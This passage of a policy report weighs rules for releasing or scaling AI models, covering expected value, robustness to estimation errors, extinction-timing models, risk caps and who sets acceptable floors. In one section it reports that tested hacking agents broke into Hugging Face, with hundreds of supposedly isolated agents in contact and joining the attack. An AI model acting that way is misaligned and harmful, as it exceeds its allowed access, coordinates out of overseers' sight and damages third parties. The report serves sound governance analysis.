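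The assumption is crude. A model that can do ten-hour tasks is not necessarily ten times as likely to cause a disaster as one that can do one-hour tasks. The chance might hardly change until the model can complete a whole attack and then rise steeply, as success rates did on Zero Energy. A regulator using the table has to decide which of these errors resembles the one she is worried about, which is a judgement about the world that she can't get from the robustness calculation.

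Errors can also combine. If the developer's estimate is six months old and the chance has grown threefold since, and suspicion hid 43% of the misbehaviour, the true chance is more than five times her figure. Together these errors push the expected value of the broad release below 0, though neither would alone. The example also treats the cost of an incident as known. If she has underestimated the chance and the cost by the same factor, the broad release breaks even when each is 2.2 times her estimate and the staged release when each is 3.9 times. Those margins are much smaller than the 5 and 15 times that apply when only the chance is wrong, and nobody has measured how well developers estimate the cost.

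### Harms that are not on the list

Letting an estimate be wrong by some factor can account for a danger that the developer identified but misjudged, perhaps because an attacker was more skilled than she thought, a measurement was out of date, or a test made the model look safer than it is. It cannot account for a danger she left out, because she has implicitly given that danger a chance of zero, and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

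In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Every leading developer already listed hacking as a danger, but a calculation like the running example leaves out harm that comes from testing rather than from customers. The example gives holding the model back a value of 0 however wrong the estimates are. Yet a company that withholds a model from the public may still test it, and the Hugging Face break-in, AISI's incident and Anthropic's four cases all happened during tests. Counting that danger would lower the value of all three options, an effect that multiplying the 1% and 0.2% by larger factors would not show.

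In its August Risk Report, Anthropic explicitly claims that its list is complete, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". This is better than leaving the assumption unstated, since a reader can dispute it. One limitation the report gives is that a model's abilities and inclinations could change suddenly as models grow. No factor based on earlier models would capture such a change.

A developer could add an allowance to her risk estimate for dangers she has not thought of, and base its size on how often past incidents fell outside her list of known dangers. This works only if she notices the incidents. Anthropic's fourth case dates from January 2026, but the company's July search missed it, and staff found it in August while collecting records to share with METR. Any incident count made during those roughly seven months would have left it out.

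## What would each rule recommend for releasing or scaling an AI system?

Economists and philosophers have calculated how large a risk of human extinction the expected benefits of advanced AI could justify. Their answers range from under 1% to more than 95%, mostly because they value money and long lives differently and make different assumptions about what would happen without the technology.

### Growth against extinction

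Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a fixed chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Society decides how many years to run it. The best point to stop is the level of consumption *c\** at which

$$v(c^*)=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States today, because people there value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them relative to staying alive, so *v* rises. Once *v* reaches *g/δ*, another year of growth is no longer worth the extinction risk.

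How fast *v* rises depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with *γ*. At *γ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Above 1, well-being has a ceiling. Jones illustrates the difference with made-up yearly chances of extinction. If the chance is 1% and *γ* is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, growing 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, after running a risk of about 4%. If the yearly chance is 2%, it should never start, even at *γ* = 1.

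In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk at which adoption still has a higher expected value than continuing with 2% growth. This break-even risk also measures robustness if the floor is the welfare of a world without AI. If a developer estimates the risk at 1%, a break-even risk of 4.9% means that the true risk could be 4.9 times her estimate before adoption fell below the floor.

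| *γ* | What the AI brings | Largest acceptable risk | How many times too low a 1% estimate could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 10% growth | 35% | 35 |
| 2 | 10% growth | 4.9% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 10% growth | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 | Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | 29 |
| 3 | 10% growth and half the death rate | 26.5% | 26.5 |

Someone who maximises expected value and trusts the 1% estimate adopts the AI in every row. A robust satisficer would ask whether the margin is large enough to allow for error in that estimate. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a forecasting study in which the 75th percentile of opinion on AI's worst risks was about 100 times the 25th, and no row allows for an error that large.

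In the row with infinite consumption, the acceptable risk is still limited because, at *γ* = 2, well-being cannot exceed 7 units and the average American already has 6. Extinction would remove those 6 units and unlimited wealth would add only 1, which justifies a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth would deliver about half of that gain anyway, so the limit falls to one in fourteen.

Longer lives avoid this ceiling because they add years instead of money. Whether AI extends lives also determines whether caring more about the future raises or lowers the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption, *γ* = 2 and very little discounting, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if AI does not change death rates and rises to 91% if AI halves them.

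Jones leaves out the option of delaying to make AI safer. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, though he acknowledges that many people would not. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to allow for pauses. A year later, an update to the post reported that a programming error had hidden cases in which the best choice was to pause.

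### The cost of waiting

Jones compares AI with a world of steady growth and hundred-year lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it with the deaths that everyone now alive faces without it. He considers only the interests of existing people. Without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), they have about 40 years left on average. If it goes well and medicine can keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they have about 1,400. Launching at once then increases their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

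A developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer. About one person in forty dies each year in Bostrom's model, so when the risk is small, a year's delay has to cut the risk by roughly two and a half percentage points to be worth it. The next table gives the best delay for a risk that starts at 50%, using figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Future years count fully | Future years discounted at 3% | Discounted at 3%, with life twice as good afterwards |
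|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

The best delay depends almost entirely on how one values life after the launch if safety research is slow, but is nearly the same in all three columns if research is fast. A developer confident of fast progress could therefore wait three or four years without settling the ethical question, which is the kind of conclusion RAND's method is designed to find.

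Bostrom usually favors building the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He warns that a pause may come too early and discredit later ones, push the work to less careful developers, or leave unused computing power that produces a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

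An earlier timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), led to lower figures. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so sharing safety techniques may not always reduce the danger.

The later paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats delay as useful only because safety research continues during it. Without that research, delay just gives existing models more time to do harm. Even with it, a month of delay is harmful if the safety regime used to estimate the research's productivity would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses 40% for such a regime, so a guess more than about nine percentage points higher would make delay harmful.

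### Robust analyses of AI policy

Writers on AI policy recommend robust methods more often than they use them. Mengesha's proposal to use RDM to look for weaknesses is typical. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, comes closest to calculating robustness, though he does not use the term. He asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe and to limit delay to twelve months, the time a rival would need to catch up. The regulator has to commit before anyone knows how much protection safety research provides.

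Gan takes his figures from the AI Futures Project, which assumes that at full speed the last stage of development would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. In his plans, the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then starts its original schedule late. Because computing power doubles every six months, a lab that starts a year late needs an eighth of its computers to follow that schedule instead of half.

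| Plan | How far research productivity can fall short of the estimate | Loss of customer services over five years | Chance of catastrophe if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months of safety work, then all spare computing on safety | 31% | 13% | 2% |
| Cheapest plan that keeps both promises on the estimate | 0% | 4.1% | 8% |
| Twelve months of safety work, then the usual share on safety | Breaks the ceiling even on the estimate | 4.7% | 9% |

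Gan also proves that no plan could tolerate a shortfall of more than 43%. The plan that takes the least from customer services has no robustness, for the reason Ben-Haim gave. It only just meets the ceiling when the estimate is right. Tolerating a 31% shortfall takes about nine more percentage points from customer services. It also leaves customers with nothing for 30 months, which a company that depends on them would probably not survive. The margin depends on early safety research still protecting later, stronger models. If half of that knowledge were lost, the plan would fail even if the best estimate were right.

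Koh and Sanguanmoo apply maximin to a different unknown, what a developer will privately learn about its technology. They prove that the regulator gets the best guarantee from a flat fee and a hard limit on development. Below the limit, extra research costs the developer no more tax, so it will stop voluntarily if it learns bad enough news. At the limit, it must stop whatever it believes. They compare this to the regulatory sandboxes in which many countries let firms test financial products.

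In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) argues that public bodies should not rely on any single forecast, but should adopt rules that are usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Xavier recommends classifying each use by how easily officials could reverse a mistake, setting triggers in advance for tightening or suspending access, and reviewing everything every three or six months. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends early action that regulators can scale up and adjust. This advice is sensible, but Xavier has not tested the framework, and it includes no measure for comparing two plans that both satisfy it.

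### Adding the option to hold back

Earlier in the running example, holding the model back was worth 0. If that value is right, no error about the chance of an incident can change it. Holding back therefore meets a floor of 0 at every horizon of uncertainty, which makes it more robust than the staged release, with a robustness of 14, or the broad release, with 4. A robust satisficer with this floor would never release a model whose harms were uncertain. If she raised the floor to 1, holding back would never meet it, and she would choose the staged release.

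Now suppose a rival is about to release a similar model, and the developer estimates that holding back would lead to a loss of 10. If the true loss could be up to (1 + *h*) times that, the robustness of holding back is (−10 − *r*)/10, or zero if that is negative.

| Floor | Broad release | Staged release | Holding back, free | Holding back, estimated cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.95 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 |
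| 0 | 4 | 14 | Unlimited | 0 |
| −50 | 6.5 | 26.5 | Unlimited | 4 |
| −100 | 9 | 39 | Unlimited | 9 |

A cost of 10 for holding back is small beside the other figures, yet it moves that option from first place to last at any floor above −100 but no higher than 0. The expected-value recommendation changes far less. If holding back is free, the developer should hold back once the true chance of an incident is more than 15 times her estimate. With a cost of 10, that factor rises to 17.5.

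She also has to decide what the 10 represents. It might be the harm from the rival's model, for example a 0.5% chance of the same incident. If the rival will release anyway, that harm occurs whatever she does, so she should subtract it from all three options. Their estimated values become 70 for the broad release, 46 for the staged one and −10 for holding back. If errors also multiply the chance of an incident from the rival's model, the robustness values at a floor of −50 are 4, 6.9 and 4. The staged release loses most of its lead, although only the way she counts the rival's harm has changed.

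The developer can count the loss of 10 against holding back alone only if she believes that her own release would prevent it, perhaps by winning customers from a more careless firm. If she is answerable only for harm that her own model adds, the loss from holding back is zero again. She must decide which losses to count under either rule. Bostrom accepts risks that Jones would refuse largely because of what he assumes happens without AI.

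### Taking it in steps

A developer can revise her decision later. Suppose she starts with a staged release and, halfway through the model's useful life, decides whether to open it to everyone. As before, the estimated chances are either right or eight times too low.

| Plan | Estimates right | True chances eight times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Broad release throughout | 80 | −60 |
| Staged release throughout | 56 | 28 |
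| Staged, then broad only if the estimates prove right | 68 | 28 |
| Staged, then broad regardless | 68 | −16 |

Waiting for the evidence is never worse than keeping the limits throughout. It has a higher expected value than a broad release if the second case is more than 12% likely. Without the chance to learn, the staged release has a higher expected value than a broad release only if that probability is above 21%. Waiting satisfies both rules if the developer thinks the second case is more than 12% likely and the minimum outcome it will accept in both cases is 28 or lower.

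The plan depends on her finding out which case she is in. Suppose she gives the second, dangerous case a 20% probability and watches only for severe incidents. During the staged half, the chance of one is 0.1% in the first case and 0.8% in the second. A quiet period should lower her probability for the second case only to 19.9%. If she expands because the period was quiet, she is following the last plan in the table, which falls below 0 in the dangerous case.

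Koh and Sanguanmoo found that this is the worst kind of learning for a regulator. As long as no disaster happens, the developer stays just optimistic enough to continue, while the regulator, with the same belief, would stop. They propose a limit that moves only when the regulator's own beliefs change. For a release, the limit could be the number of users, and the evidence could be events frequent enough to count, such as successful attempts to get past the safeguards. If the evidence exposes the dangerous case at least 36% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the plan's expected value in that case is at least 0.

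Testing can supply some of this evidence. Bostrom extends his model with tests, each of which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The tests distinguish terrible systems from tolerable ones but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Letting the launch date depend on the results raised expected value in all eight of his scenarios, by at most 3.6%. It moved the average launch two years earlier in one scenario and nearly two years later in another.

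Scaling up a training run is harder to undo than widening access. A company can withdraw a service, but its researchers still know how to build the model, and thieves can copy a model that the company never released. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore treat research as irreversible. So a tripwire on training has to trigger before the run, based on results from smaller models.

Gan and Bostrom disagree about when a lab should pause to learn. Under Gan's main assumptions, a year's pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Bostrom would rather pause late, when the lab can study the finished system. Gan tested that idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to start the pause moved to about the ninth month, but pausing then lowered the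 chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing immediately. With only one of the two changes, pausing at or near the start remained best. A late pause also cannot undo an earlier breach of the risk ceiling.

### Should catastrophe have a floor?

The case for a fixed limit on catastrophic risk is clearest where expected value goes wrong. In Jones's model with *γ* at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers a higher *γ*. A regulator with a fixed limit could reject the gamble without settling the value of *γ*.

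However, a fixed limit on risk does not account for what people lose by waiting. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If AI could prevent many of those deaths, a regulator who rejected a 2% risk because her limit was 1% might cause more deaths than she prevented. That argument is weaker for someone who also counts future generations, since extinction would prevent those lives too.

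A limit can also be much looser than it sounds. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. Three companies at the cap for 30 months would together create a 59% risk. A single company at the cap would reach the 4.9% that Jones calculates for *γ* = 2 in five months. Whoever enforces the cap has to estimate the risk, so a cap does not remove the need for probabilities.

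Small chances of vast gains or losses can change an option's expected value greatly. Suppose someone argues that the broad release has a one-in-1,000 chance of a medical breakthrough worth 100,000. That would add 100 to its expected value, while an equal chance of a loss that size would lower it from 80 to −20. If the chance were one in 10,000, the effect would be a tenth as large, but no release record could distinguish the two probabilities. A limit on the probability of disaster keeps the speculative gain out of the decision, but it also allows the speculative loss whenever its probability is under the limit.

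An expected value calculation can also limit the influence of vast gains by capping well-being, as Jones does when *γ* > 1. Extinction remains almost as bad as it was without the cap, so the decision maker becomes cautious without a separate rule.

### Who sets the floor

A lab has the best information about its own model, but its financial commitments may affect the floor it sets. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments can honestly say that it needs a great deal of revenue. In the running example, any floor between 50 and 80 makes the broad release the robust choice. If the company's commitments put its floor in that range, it would have settled its release policy when it signed the contracts. Rosenbacke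 and colleagues want companies to record such earlier choices and who was responsible for each, because a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions.

A regulator can set a limit on harm to outsiders without considering the lab's costs, though she may be tempted to choose a convenient one. Gan set his ceiling at about 1.6% a month per company because a lab that slowed down to stay under it would use exactly the year of delay that the rival allows. That is reasonable for an illustration, but a regulator who did the same would be deriving the acceptable risk from the timetable. With the 1% cap, Gan's most robust plan could tolerate a shortfall in research productivity of about 24%, down from 31%.

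The public bears most of the risk, and its members have good reasons to disagree. At *γ* = 2 and a 2% yearly chance of extinction, Jones's formula gives a stopping point of 0.86 times average American consumption. Anyone who consumes less than that gains from starting the AI, but the average American does not. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. A limit set by well-off people in rich countries may therefore be stricter than others would choose. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) recommends involving the public in such decisions and reports evidence from climate policy that participation improved decisions. Participation would reveal the disagreement before a limit was set, though it would not resolve it.

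A lab that has already decided on a release can usually justify it under either rule with a low enough estimate or a high enough floor, no matter who sets the floor. If the only alternative is holding back, the lab need only say that a rival is close. With a floor of 0, any loss from holding back, however small, disqualifies that option. Nobody can check the claim afterwards, because nobody sees what would have happened if the lab had waited.

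A lab could make this harder by publishing its floor, its estimates and its assumed loss from waiting before it sees the test results. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally for committing in advance. Their example is stock exchanges, which decide beforehand how far prices must fall before trading stops, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. They ask labs to name the person who can stop a release and to test whether the stop works. They also ask how many decisions changed after someone objected, which they consider a better measure of control than the number of stops. They write that at most labs today, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.
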